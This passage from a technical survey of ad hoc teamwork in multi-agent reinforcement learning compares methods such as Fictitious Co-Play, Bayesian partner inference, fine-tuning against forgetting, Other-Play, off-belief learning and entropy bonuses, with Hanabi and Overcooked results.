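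Partners that learn are even harder to adapt to. Loftin and Oliehoek explain that existing guarantees require a "flexible" partner, meaning one with whom the agent can judge any strategy by trying it for a fixed number of rounds, regardless of what happened earlier. A partner who responds to the agent's whole record is not flexible. For example, after 100 rounds of action 1, the agent may need to play action 2 for more than 100 rounds before the partner changes its response. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that in some games no learning algorithm can match the best fixed strategy with every adaptive partner, even when each fixed strategy would reliably be rewarded in the end.

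Finally, an agent may recognise its partner but have no good response to it. Suppose designers treat always-1 and always-2 partners as a single "stubborn" type and train one response for both. If the two are equally common, the best single response is to play action 3 throughout, which earns 10 with each partner instead of 19 or 20. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) describes a worse case, where the best response to a type is the worst response to every individual partner of that type. An agent would have the same difficulty if its neural network were too small to store separate responses, or if it met only some of the habits in training.

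### Training with a varied population

Designers can teach an agent to adapt without telling it how to identify anyone. Fictitious Co-Play, the method that lost 92 points of self-play reward in an OvercookedV2 kitchen, is a standard example. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced it for Overcooked. It works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from different random starting numbers, so that they can settle on different conventions.
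2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts.
3. Freeze these partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The new agent's network includes an LSTM, a component that carries information from one time step to the next.

Because the partners cannot adapt, the new agent has to adapt to them. Training rewards it for its average score over the whole pool, so the best policy will use a partner's early behaviour to choose its later actions wherever that raises the average. In the ten-round game, a pool with equal numbers of always-1 and always-2 partners would favour the safe opening followed by copying. If more than three quarters of the pool always played action 1, training would favour opening with action 1. The mix of partners in the pool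 thus determines which partners the agent loses reward with while it identifies them.

When Strouse and colleagues left out the partially trained partners and used only fully trained ones, the number of soups delivered per episode fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitation of a human player, and from 11.2 to 6.9 with a varied set of unfamiliar self-play agents. An expert partner always does its share of the work, so an agent trained only with experts gets no practice helping a partner who doesn't. Strouse and colleagues found that 32 original agents were enough in Overcooked, but they warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large number to cover all the strategies.

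An agent given a memory also may not learn to use it. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, found that agents with long memories barely improved over repeated episodes with the same fixed partner, and that longer memories and larger networks did not solve the problem. An extra training task may help. In *ConventionPlay*, the agents with memory also learn to predict which partner from the pool they are playing with.

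### Working out the partner's type

The alternative is to build identification into the agent. The designers give it a list of partner types and a response to each, and the agent keeps track of how likely each type is. As *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) explains, such methods start with prior beliefs, often treating all types as equally likely, and update them from the history of play. The basic rule is Bayes' theorem:

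$$P(\text{type} \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\text{history} \mid \text{type}) \times P(\text{type})$$

Suppose partners in the ten-round game follow their habit 95% of the time and play the opposite action otherwise. If the agent starts with equal odds and sees action 1 once, the probability that action 1 is the partner's habit rises to 95%. Seeing action 1 again raises it to 99.7%.

Barrett and Stone (2015), in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, used a related method, PLASTIC-Policy, in a simulated football game where attackers try to score against defenders on half a pitch. Their agent first practised for 100,000 episodes with each of seven teams built by other developers. It used the recordings from each team to learn a policy for playing with that team and a model that predicts how the positions on the pitch will change. The model finds the most similar recorded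 situation and uses what happened next as its prediction.

When the agent joins a team without knowing which one it is, it gives each of the seven a weight $w_t$. After every action, it compares what happened with the prediction for each team. If the model for team $t$ gave the outcome a probability of $P_t$, the new weight is

$$w_t \leftarrow w_t\,\bigl(1 - 0.1\,(1 - P_t)\bigr)$$

The agent then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and plays the policy for the team with the largest weight. Before rescaling, a single bad prediction can reduce a weight by at most 10%. Barrett and Stone chose this gentler rule because Bayes' theorem could rule out a similar team after one bad prediction.

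The agent soon scored about as often as one that knew from the start which team it had joined. Updating after every action helped, since a rival method that learned only from whether the team scored was still improving slowly after 100 episodes. The agent had practised with all seven teams, so the result suggests that an agent can learn to earn about as much reward as a specialist with a partner it knows but does not at first recognise.

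An agent can sometimes earn more, however, by weighing each action's reward across all the types than by playing the best response to the most likely type. In the ten-round game with equal odds, an agent that responded to the most likely type would open with action 1 or 2 and average 18. Opening with action 3 earns 19, but the agent would never choose it because it is not the best response to either type. The agent also needs realistic prior beliefs. If nine out of ten meetings are with the known partner but the agent starts with equal odds, it will open safely and needlessly give up a point in each of those nine meetings.

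A partner may also fit none of the types. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) discusses absolute continuity, the condition that, roughly, the agent's beliefs do not rule out anything the partner might do. Without it, the agent's predictions may never converge on the partner's behaviour. Suppose a partner alternates between actions 1 and 2, while the agent believes that every partner sticks to one of them. If the agent plays safe in the first round and then copies the partner's last action, it clashes in all nine remaining rounds and ends with −17. An agent that alternated in step with the partner would earn 20.

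Identifying a partner is harder in Hanabi because the partner's actions depend on cards that the agent cannot see. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) have the agent guess its hidden cards by assuming that the partner follows a particular policy, then use that guess to revise its estimate of the policy. As the game goes on, the agent discards any policy that would almost never have produced the partner's latest action, and it responds to the policy it has guessed most often so far.

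Their agent assumes that the best teammate for each policy in its library is a copy of that policy. Their results from a cooperative volleyball game cast some doubt on this. One agent kept the ball in play for an average of 1,979 time units with its copy and about 2,200 with a simple scripted player, though it exchanged more passes with its copy. If that agent were the partner, identifying it perfectly and copying it would still leave a best-response gap of over 200 time units of play.

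## The case for training a generalist first and specialising later

If an agent's library holds no good response to its partner, one remedy is to let the agent keep learning. Designers first train a generalist that copes with many partners, then train it further, or *fine-tune* it, once they know which partner or task it will have.

The argument that robustness must reduce reward applies to a single policy, but a designer can use more than one. For example, in the matrix game, they can keep an agent that always plays action 3 for use with strangers, and train a copy of it until the copy plays action 1 with the known partner. The copy has a best-response gap of zero, and the original is as robust as before. The designer therefore doesn't need a single policy that plays well with both familiar teammates and strangers, which few policies do in games like Hanabi.

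The practice may not lose any real reward either. If the designers have the partner's program, the copy can make its mistakes in simulation before the two work together. Fine-tuning can also teach the agent about a partner that its original training left out, whereas an agent that relies on memory alone must already have learned a suitable response.

How well this works depends on how much practice the copy needs and whether the agent must still work with its earlier partners.

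### A generalist trained across kitchens

Cross-Environment Cooperation is one way to train the generalist. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents only with copies of themselves, as in ordinary self-play, but kept changing the kitchen. Their generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places pots, onions, plates and serving points at random, and sometimes rotates the room 90 degrees. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens in which the cooks can make soup. An agent that sees only one kitchen can memorise a route, such as going to the third square from the left, but this doesn't work when the pot is in a different place in each kitchen.

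The first test of the idea was a small game where two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward for standing on different green squares. Both squares are equally far away, so ordinary self-play agents settle on an arbitrary rule about who goes where, and often clash with strangers. Agents that had practised with the squares in random places scored 0.931 with strangers in an arrangement they had never seen, where perfect play would have scored 0.955. Without memory, these agents never reached a positive reward in training. With two pairs of squares to choose from, the method scored only 0.404 with strangers, though this still beat Fictitious Co-Play's 0.251.

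For the main test, Jha and colleagues trained six agents per method, each with a different random seed. They compared their generalists with agents trained by ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict its actions. Agents using these methods trained separately in each of the five standard kitchens, where the generalists never trained. All agents trained for 3 billion steps, and the researchers tested them in the standard kitchens and in 100 new ones.

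They then made five copies of each generalist, one per standard kitchen, and trained each copy in its kitchen for another 100 million steps, a thirtieth of the original training. They again used self-play, but with a lower learning rate.

Before fine-tuning, the generalists averaged 130.5 in cross-play in the standard kitchens, more than any of the rivals that had trained there. Fine-tuning substantially raised cross-play scores in the chosen kitchen. But in the 100 new kitchens, the fine-tuned agents averaged 41.7, less than the generalists they came from. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero in the new kitchens.

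This is a trade-off across tasks, not across partners. The fine-tuned agents practised in one kitchen and got worse in others. Jha and colleagues did not test whether training with one particular partner made them worse with the rest. In the chosen kitchen, the fine-tuned agents did better with unfamiliar partners, even though they had practised only with copies of themselves. Specialising in a task therefore doesn't have to make an agent more dependent on private conventions. Jha and colleagues leave open how an agent could earn still more in one kitchen while staying as adaptable.

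Changing the environment does not always prevent private conventions either. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a foraging game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with changing goal locations coped well with new locations, but their scores dropped when they were paired with new partners. Agents from separate runs also developed different habits in the Counter Circuit kitchen. When holding an onion below the right-hand pot, some preferred to walk left and others preferred to use the pot.

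Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the environment and the partner. As in Fictitious Co-Play, they trained a group of self-play agents and then a new agent with that group, but both stages ran across many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what the game would look like one step later, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. In the foraging game it scored about twice as much as the earlier generalists when both the partner and the goal locations were new, and it beat them in Overcooked as well. With familiar partners and familiar locations all the methods did well, so the broader training had no obvious cost there. (Jha and colleagues had tried a different combination, adding E3T's partly random partners to their own method. Cross-play in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2, perhaps because the agents needed larger networks and longer training.)

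### How much practice a new partner takes

Fine-tuning with one particular partner has had its clearest test in Hanabi. Nekoei and colleagues wanted to know how quickly existing agents could learn to play with partners from other training methods. Written out, the adaptation regret of learner $i$ with partner $j$ over $T$ games is

$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^{*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^{t}\right]$$

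where $C_{ij}^{t}$ is the score of learner $i$ with partner $j$ in game $t$, and $C_j^{*}$ is the most that anyone could score with that partner. If the learner starts 9 points short and never improves, its regret grows by 9 every game. If it improves until it plays perfectly with the partner, its regret stops growing.

Nekoei and colleagues set $C_j^{*}$ to 25, the perfect score, in their experiments, so regret includes points that no teammate could earn. With a partner whose best teammate averages 24, regret rises by one point per game even when the learner has nothing left to learn. They found that other choices of $C_j^{*}$ hardly affected the comparison between learners.

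Suppose, as a simple model, that a learner closes its gap at a steady rate over $n$ games. If it plays $N$ games with the partner, it recovers the following share of the reward it would have lost without learning:

$$\frac{N}{2n}\ \text{ if } N \le n, \qquad\qquad 1-\frac{n}{2N}\ \text{ if } N > n$$

With $n$ at one million, an agent that plays 1,000 games recovers 0.05% of the loss, and one that plays ten million recovers 95%. A human partner could offer something closer to 1,000 games, while ten million is realistic only if the partner is a program that can play in a fast simulator.

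The number of games needed turned out to be very large. Nekoei and colleagues put together three sets of five partners. Each partner had to be strong, meaning it could score highly with at least one teammate. The sets differed in diversity, which is high when the partners play badly with each other. Diversity is 1 minus the set's average cross-play score as a fraction of 25, so partners that averaged 5 points with each other would have a diversity of 0.8. The learners came from five training methods, including off-belief learning, which produces grounded policies, and two kinds of ordinary self-play. During the test, the partners stayed fixed and all learners continued training with the same algorithm, whichever method they had started with.

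The learners generally needed millions of games to adapt to a partner trained by another method. Off-belief learning, the method that did best with unfamiliar partners trained the same way, did not adapt faster than the rest. Independent Q-learning, a simple form of self-play, adapted as quickly in most cases. With the most diverse set of partners, the two started from about the same score. The Q-learner was ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, but the off-belief learner had overtaken it by 200,000. With the two less diverse sets, the off-belief learner was also behind at 20,000 steps, but it had started from a much lower score, so it was not necessarily learning more slowly. It reached the highest final score with the medium-diversity set, where one of the five partners was an off-belief agent.

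These results weaken the case for starting with a generalist, at least in Hanabi. Agents trained to avoid arbitrary conventions had no consistent advantage in learning a partner's conventions, and adding Other-Play to either kind of self-play made adaptation worse. However, none of these methods trained agents to adapt quickly, so the results are weak evidence about a generalist trained for that purpose.

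Some of the delay came from the training settings. Nekoei and colleagues varied four of them while a Q-learner adapted to an off-belief agent and the other way round:

- **Parallel games.** The standard set-up ran 80 threads with 80 games each. Cutting these numbers to about 20 helped, because the learner then updated its policy more often per game played. Cutting them to 5 or 10 made adaptation worse, possibly because the learner saw too little variety.
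- **Stored games.** The Q-learner adapted best with a store of about 50,000 recent games, half the usual 100,000, and did worse with very small stores. The off-belief learner seemed to do best with the smallest store tested.
- **Learning rate.** The best value was slightly higher than in the original training. Much higher values risked overshooting.
- **Batch size.** The Q-learner did best with small batches of games per update, and the off-belief learner with batches of about 256.

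Even with careful tuning, no method adapted well to a group of partners in less than thousands of games.

Later research has found faster adaptation through memory rather than fine-tuning. *CooT* (2025) tests an agent that learns about its partner from recent episodes without changing its network's weights. In five Overcooked kitchens, with 10 to 15 unfamiliar partners in each, the agent improved over the first 15 episodes and then held its score. An agent that fine-tuned itself showed no clear upward trend in 50 episodes. By contrast, long memories barely helped Jing and colleagues' agents over repeated episodes, so how an agent learns to use its memory probably matters a great deal.

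The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) responds to the call for faster adaptation in Hanabi. It gives designers only a small sample of data and tests their agents with fixed stand-ins for human players. This is closer to working with people, who will not play a huge number of games while an agent learns.

### Does the agent lose its earlier partners?

The main objection to specialising later is forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it for a new partner can overwrite what it had learned about an old one. The agent might then do well with its latest partner and badly with everyone else, which is the problem general training was meant to solve.

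Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, built a test for this called Lifelong Hanabi. They trained more than 100 agents in self-play, chose one as the learner, and trained it with five others in turn. If $a_{l,j}$ is the learner's score with partner $j$ after training with partner $l$, then its forgetting of partner $j$ by stage $t$ is

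$$f_j^{t} = \max_{l<t} a_{l,j} - a_{t,j}$$

This is the drop from the learner's best earlier score with that partner. The table gives results from the harder of two versions of the test, converted to Hanabi points. In the last column, the learner had a few more training updates with each partner before the test. Adam and SGD are two standard rules for updating a network's weights.

| Training method | Average over the five partners | Average forgetting | Average after a refresher |
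| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning, Adam | 9.8 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Replay of old games, Adam | 11.0 | 6.5 | 13.3 |
| Protected weights (online EWC), Adam | 13.8 | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Replay of old games, SGD | 12.5 | 1.3 | 12.5 |
| All partners at once, Adam | 17.5 | 0 | 19.3 |

Agents trained with plain fine-tuning lost 15 of a possible 25 points with earlier partners. Mixing in old games or protecting important weights cut this loss by more than half. Learners that used SGD had the lowest forgetting, at 1.3 points, but not the highest average score, because they also adapted more slowly to each new partner. Training with all five partners at once gave the best average by a wide margin, but it requires all five to be available together.

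The refresher column is more encouraging. A few updates after plain fine-tuning brought the average from 9.8 back up to 13.0. Using 50 updates worked considerably better than using 10, but going beyond 50 added little. Agents can apparently recover some of what they have forgotten without starting again from scratch.

Lifelong Hanabi also gives some evidence of a trade-off across partners, which the kitchen experiments do not. When the learner began training with a new partner, its scores with partners it had not yet met rose at first, then fell as training continued. The researchers suspect that the learner was overfitting to its current partner. Specialising may therefore improve play with unfamiliar partners up to a point, then make it worse.

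The effect on self-play was smaller than the gain with strangers. In the next table, the learners start as self-play specialists and then train with other partners, which is the reverse of training a generalist first. The strangers are 20 agents trained with a range of methods.

| Further training | With its own copy, before and after | With strangers, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partners in turn, with replay | 23.9 → 20.9 | 8.2 → 16.3 |
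| Partners in turn, with replay, for a learner that also predicts its own cards | 23.8 → 22.3 | 17.8 → 19.2 |
| All partners at once | 23.9 → 20.9 | 8.2 → 17.9 |

The first learner lost 3 points with its copy and gained 8 with strangers. The second, already good with strangers, lost about as much as it gained. These losses may overstate how much reward a learner must give up to become robust, since the learners stopped practising with their own copies. Someone who wanted to maintain performance with the old partner could have included it in the later training.

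### Protecting what the agent has learned

Newer experiments suggest that an agent can keep much more of its earlier skill without learning less about its current partner. In *MEAL* (2025), Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues trained an Overcooked agent with eight partners in turn, for 100 million steps each, in four of the standard kitchens. The first three partners came from a method designed to produce incompatible strategies. The other five were, in order, a planner that behaves roughly like a person, a cook that only handled onions, one that only handled plates, one that moved at random and one that stood still.

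With plain fine-tuning, the score with each partner collapsed almost as soon as training with the next one began. Two protective methods, online EWC and online MAS, preserved far more of it. In Coordination Ring, scores with the earliest partners often stayed at or above what one efficient cook could achieve alone, long after training with those partners had ended, though they became less stable towards the end of the sequence. All three methods reached similar peak scores with each new partner during training, so protecting performance with old partners appeared to do little to limit learning with new ones.

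EWC, short for elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the network's weights, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value after earlier training, and $F_i$ estimates how important that weight was to the earlier tasks. The penalty for changing a weight grows with its importance, so the agent can still change unimportant weights freely. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

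Too much protection leaves the agent unable to learn anything new. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents in a sequence of kitchens with two forms of EWC. The original form adds another penalty after each kitchen, while the online form gradually weakens its protection of old tasks. Over ten kitchens, the original form did as well as the online form, scoring 1.60 against 1.55. Over 100 kitchens, the original form scored only 0.23, while the online form scored 1.45. A sequence of eight partners is too short to rule out a similar problem.

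Agents can also keep similar scores while changing how they work together. In the easiest kitchens, online EWC preserved nearly all of the soup deliveries, but the division of labour between the two cooks changed considerably more. That is harmless when both cooks change together, as they did in that test, but it could matter with a known partner who still expects the old division.

### Shared skills and separate conventions

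A different reply to the objection is to store what all partners have in common separately from what is particular to each. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, split the agent's network into a *task module*, which it uses with everyone, and one *partner module* per partner. The agent's policy with partner $i$ multiplies the two:

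$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\; g^{t}(a \mid s)\cdot g_i^{p}(a \mid z)$$

The task module $g^t$ takes the situation $s$ and assigns a probability to each action $a$. It also passes a summary $z$ to the partner module $g_i^p$, which assigns its own probabilities. Dividing by $Z_i$ makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two players each choose one of four levers, and two of the levers give a reward if both players pull the same one. The task module gives these two good levers a probability of 48% each and the bad ones 2% each. A new partner favours the first good lever, and after a little practice the partner module gives that lever 70% and the others 10% each. Multiplying the two modules' probabilities and rescaling gives the first lever 87%, the second 12%, and the bad ones about 0.5% each. The partner module only had to learn which good lever this partner prefers, because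 the task module had already made the bad ones unlikely.

For this to work, the task module must not learn the habits of any one partner. Shih and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls the module towards the average of the agent's policies with all its training partners. Where every partner calls for the same action, the average strongly favours that action. Where they call for different actions, the average is spread over the sensible options, and a new partner module can choose among them.

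They tested this in a lever game, a block-placing game and one-colour Hanabi. Agents with the penalty generally adapted to new partners faster than agents with one shared network, agents with separate modules but no penalty, and agents trained with a standard method for fast learning. The games are small, however. One-colour Hanabi has a top score of 5, and its conventions are presumably much simpler than those of the full game.

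Separate modules can also let an agent carry a convention into a new task. Shih and colleagues changed some of the options in the lever and block games, then retrained the task module with half of the old partners while keeping their partner modules fixed. They then combined the retrained task module with the partner modules for the other half. The agent worked better with those partners on the new task than the version without the penalty, although it had never practised the new task with them. Similarly, in a small study with 46 participants, pairs who had practised a lever game together coordinated better on a new choice if it had the same two good levers as an earlier one.

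This design does not prevent forgetting by itself. When a new partner arrives, Shih and colleagues train the new partner module and the task module together, and any change to the task module also changes the policy for old partners. In Overcooked, Tomilin and colleagues found that giving each partner a separate output layer improved both scores and retention if the agent also protected the shared part of its network, but did not help plain fine-tuning. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2025) also combine separate components with protection in *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination*. Their agents share a module that captures how players relate to one another, use a separate decision-maker for each task, and protect both kinds of component. They report that this prevents severe forgetting in a battle game and a foraging game, though across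 tasks rather than partners.

Designers can prevent all forgetting by freezing the task module after the general training, or by saving a complete copy of the agent for each partner, as Jha and colleagues did for each kitchen. But then what the agent learns with one partner no longer helps it with the others, and a saved policy goes out of date if its partner changes. The agent also has to know which policy to load. Shih and colleagues told their agents who the partner was.

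## How much reward do private conventions add?

Storing a separate policy or module for every partner is worthwhile only if partners' private conventions add a good deal of reward. How much they add is the first point on which the three views disagree. If robustness necessarily reduces reward with known partners, private conventions must add reward that no shared or literal way of communicating can replace. One robust agent may be enough if they add almost none. Researchers have tested this by training agents in ways that discourage private conventions and measuring how far their self-play scores fall.

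### Taking away arbitrary labels

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes ordinary self-play in one respect. In every practice game, each copy of the agent gets its own random relabelling of the game's interchangeable parts. In Hanabi these are the five colours, which have 120 possible orders. A card that looks red to one copy may look blue to the other. If one copy hints "red" to mean "play your newest card", its partner sees a hint of "blue" in one game and "green" in the next, so the code never becomes useful. Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

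$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling and $\phi(\pi)$ is the same policy with its labels changed.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to two versions of SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), a strong self-play method for Hanabi. In the second version, the agent also learns to predict whether its own cards are ready to play or safe to discard. The researchers trained twelve agents per method, using four network designs.

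| Method | With its own copy | With the other agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play lowered the self-play score by 0.04 points in one version and 0.03 in the other, and raised the cross-play score by 12.8 and 4.4 points. Codes that depend on particular colours therefore add almost nothing in Hanabi. Agents trained with Other-Play also seem to play better with people. In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, the best Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points with human partners, compared with 9.15 for a strong self-play agent.

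Other-Play still allows many conventions, so this doesn't mean that conventions in general add nothing. Numbers in Hanabi are not interchangeable, because players must play the 1s first, so a number hint can still carry an agreed meaning. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That convention is arbitrary, but it works just as well when the colours are swapped. The agents may have lost so little because they replaced one kind of convention with another.

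### Starting from literal meaning

Measuring what all conventions add requires an agent that uses none. Hu and colleagues found a way to train one in 2021, with off-belief learning. A player who receives a hint in Hanabi can update its beliefs about its own cards with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{cards}\mid\text{hint}) \propto P(\text{hint}\mid\text{cards},\,\text{partner's policy}) \times P(\text{cards})$$

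How much a player learns from a hint depends on the conventions in its partner's policy. Suppose a player thinks that its green card has a 30% chance of being playable. If its partner hints at green only when the green card is playable, the hint raises that chance to 100%. If its partner hints at random, the player learns only which card is green.

In off-belief learning, the agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had made them. When $\pi_0$ is random, hints have only their literal meaning. But the agent must still expect its partner to play sensibly later, or it would have no reason to give hints. In the pet-guessing game, agents trained to play well with a random partner ended the game for a reward of 1, because Bob, acting at random, would gain nothing from seeing the pet. Off-belief learning avoids this by finding the policy $\pi_1$ that is best on the assumption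 that $\pi_0$ chose every earlier move and $\pi_1$ will choose every later one.

Hu and colleagues apply this to Hanabi by first training a network to guess a player's hidden cards as if all earlier moves had been random. On each turn, the program samples a possible hand from this network, simulates the next moves with that hand and trains the agent on the resulting reward.

The result is a level 1 agent. Repeating the process with level 1 as $\pi_0$ gives level 2, and so on. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner shares useful facts, as a level 1 agent would. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason against it. These inferences are conventions of a sort, but they don't depend on chance. Hu and colleagues prove that a given $\pi_0$ leads to only one $\pi_1$, so separate runs should end up with the same policy. The proof covers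 turn-based games such as Hanabi. If two players have to make matching choices at the same time, off-belief learning can settle on either option, just as self-play can.

The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Rank Bot prefers number hints, and Color Bot prefers colour hints. Clone Bot imitates people, using records from an online board game site. A team that loses its third life scores zero.

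| Method | Own copy | Separate runs | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
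| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The SAD row is not directly comparable with the others. Hu and colleagues trained five agents for each of the other methods, but for SAD they reused the twelve agents from the Other-Play study, which have different network designs. That mixture may explain some of SAD's low cross-play score. The self-play agent that the researchers downloaded for the 2020 test with people averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but they had chosen it for its good cross-play.

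Level 1 scores 3.2 points (about 13%) less than Other-Play in self-play. This is the best available estimate of what conventions add in two-player Hanabi, though it may be a little high because the trained agent only approximates the best grounded policy. The agent seems to use almost no conventions. For more than 60% of the cards it played, the information available to it established both colour and number. For another 28%, that information established only the number, but the researchers inspected those cases and found that the cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

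Level 2 recovers about three quarters of the loss, and level 4 recovers all but 0.04 points. Separate runs of level 4 also average 23.76 points with each other. Conventions are therefore worth about 3 points in this game, but agents can get nearly all of that reward without private ones, by using conventions that independent runs reach through the same steps of reasoning.

### A partner with conventions of its own

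Unlike a team of copies, an agent that joins an existing partner cannot choose its conventions freely. With Rank Bot, the level 4 agent averages 14.46 points and Other-Play averages 22.81. A best response to Rank Bot would earn at least as much as Other-Play, so the level 4 agent's best-response gap is at least 8.35 points, or about 200 times its self-play loss. The true gap is probably nearer 10, because Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent, and those agents average 24.14 with their own copies.

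Rank Bot's origin gives Other-Play an unfair advantage in a ranking of methods, but it doesn't weaken this estimate, because the best teammate can come from any source. Other-Play, in turn, scores 4.05 with Color Bot, at least 17.7 points below the best response.

The gap may persist because agents' conventions become more specific as they add levels of reasoning, and so suit some partners better and others worse. From level 2 to level 4, the average score rises by 3 points with Color Bot and falls by 1.5 with Rank Bot. Avoiding conventions altogether doesn't help either, as the level 1 agent averages only 10.83 with Rank Bot, 12 points below Other-Play. It ignores the meaning of Rank Bot's signals, and Rank Bot presumably reads signals into hints that the level 1 agent meant literally.

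### Adding randomness during training

Off-belief learning needs a separate model of the hidden cards at every level. Forkel and colleagues get similar results in Hanabi by changing one setting of an ordinary self-play method. Many such methods keep the agent exploring by giving it a small bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over its possible actions. A number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and Forkel and colleagues made $\alpha$ much larger than usual.

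They prove that every cooperative game of the standard type has a finite threshold for $\alpha$. Above it, the bonus is large enough that training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable options alike. Agents from separate runs therefore score as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Without the bonus, several policies can be equally good, and the starting point determines which one the agent learns.

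The theorem applies to idealised training, in which the program stores separate probabilities for every possible history and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered the noisy steps of real training, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof. They still believe the stronger result is true.

A large bonus lowers the score because it rewards the agent for sometimes choosing bad actions. At the end of training, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$ is

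$$\pi(a\mid h) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a,h)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $Q(a,h)$ is the reward that the agent can expect after taking that action. In the matrix game where action 3 is safe, Forkel and colleagues found that the threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, the formula gives a probability of about 44% for action 3 and 28% for each of the others. Two such agents average 0.69, which is less than the 1 they would earn if both always chose action 3.

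Forkel and colleagues recover the lost reward by having the trained agent always take its most likely action. Better actions have higher probabilities, so the most likely action is the best one, even if the agent often chose others during training. In the matrix game, the agent then always plays action 3 and earns a reward of 1.

The next table gives results in Hanabi with two to five players. In each cell, the first number is the average with copies of the agent, and the second is the average across separate runs. The last column shows results for a network that processes public information separately from the player's view of other players' hands.

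| Players | Low entropy | High entropy | High entropy, split network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 |

Agents with the split network lose 0.02 points in self-play with two players, and at most 0.36 with any number of players. They must be using conventions, because they score well above the 21 points or so that a grounded policy earns. But separate runs learn compatible conventions, as they do in off-belief learning.

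Low entropy does not always produce such poor cross-play. In another experiment with apparently the same settings, low-entropy agents in the two-player game averaged 22.78 in cross-play, compared with 15.45 in the table, though each figure comes from only four runs. Cross-play also depends on other settings. When Forkel and colleagues kept the high entropy bonus but changed how the agents estimated future reward, cross-play fell to 7.94 while self-play stayed at 24.43. They tested these agents only with one another, so it is unknown how the agents would score with partners such as Rank Bot.

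In the original Overcooked kitchens, stronger entropy bonuses raised cross-play scores and sometimes self-play scores too. Some scores were still improving at $\alpha = 0.5$, while earlier research on the game had used values of 0.1 or less. The bonuses probably help because random actions take the cooks into situations they would otherwise never practise. Gessler and colleagues found, by varying the starting positions, that unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble in these kitchens.

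### Where high entropy gives poor policies

The most likely action is the best reply to a partner who is still acting partly at random, which may not be the best reply to the partner's final policy. Forkel and colleagues demonstrate this problem using their versions of the pet-guessing game, in which Alice either takes a penalty of 3 or 8 to let Bob see the pet or ends the game for a reward of 1.

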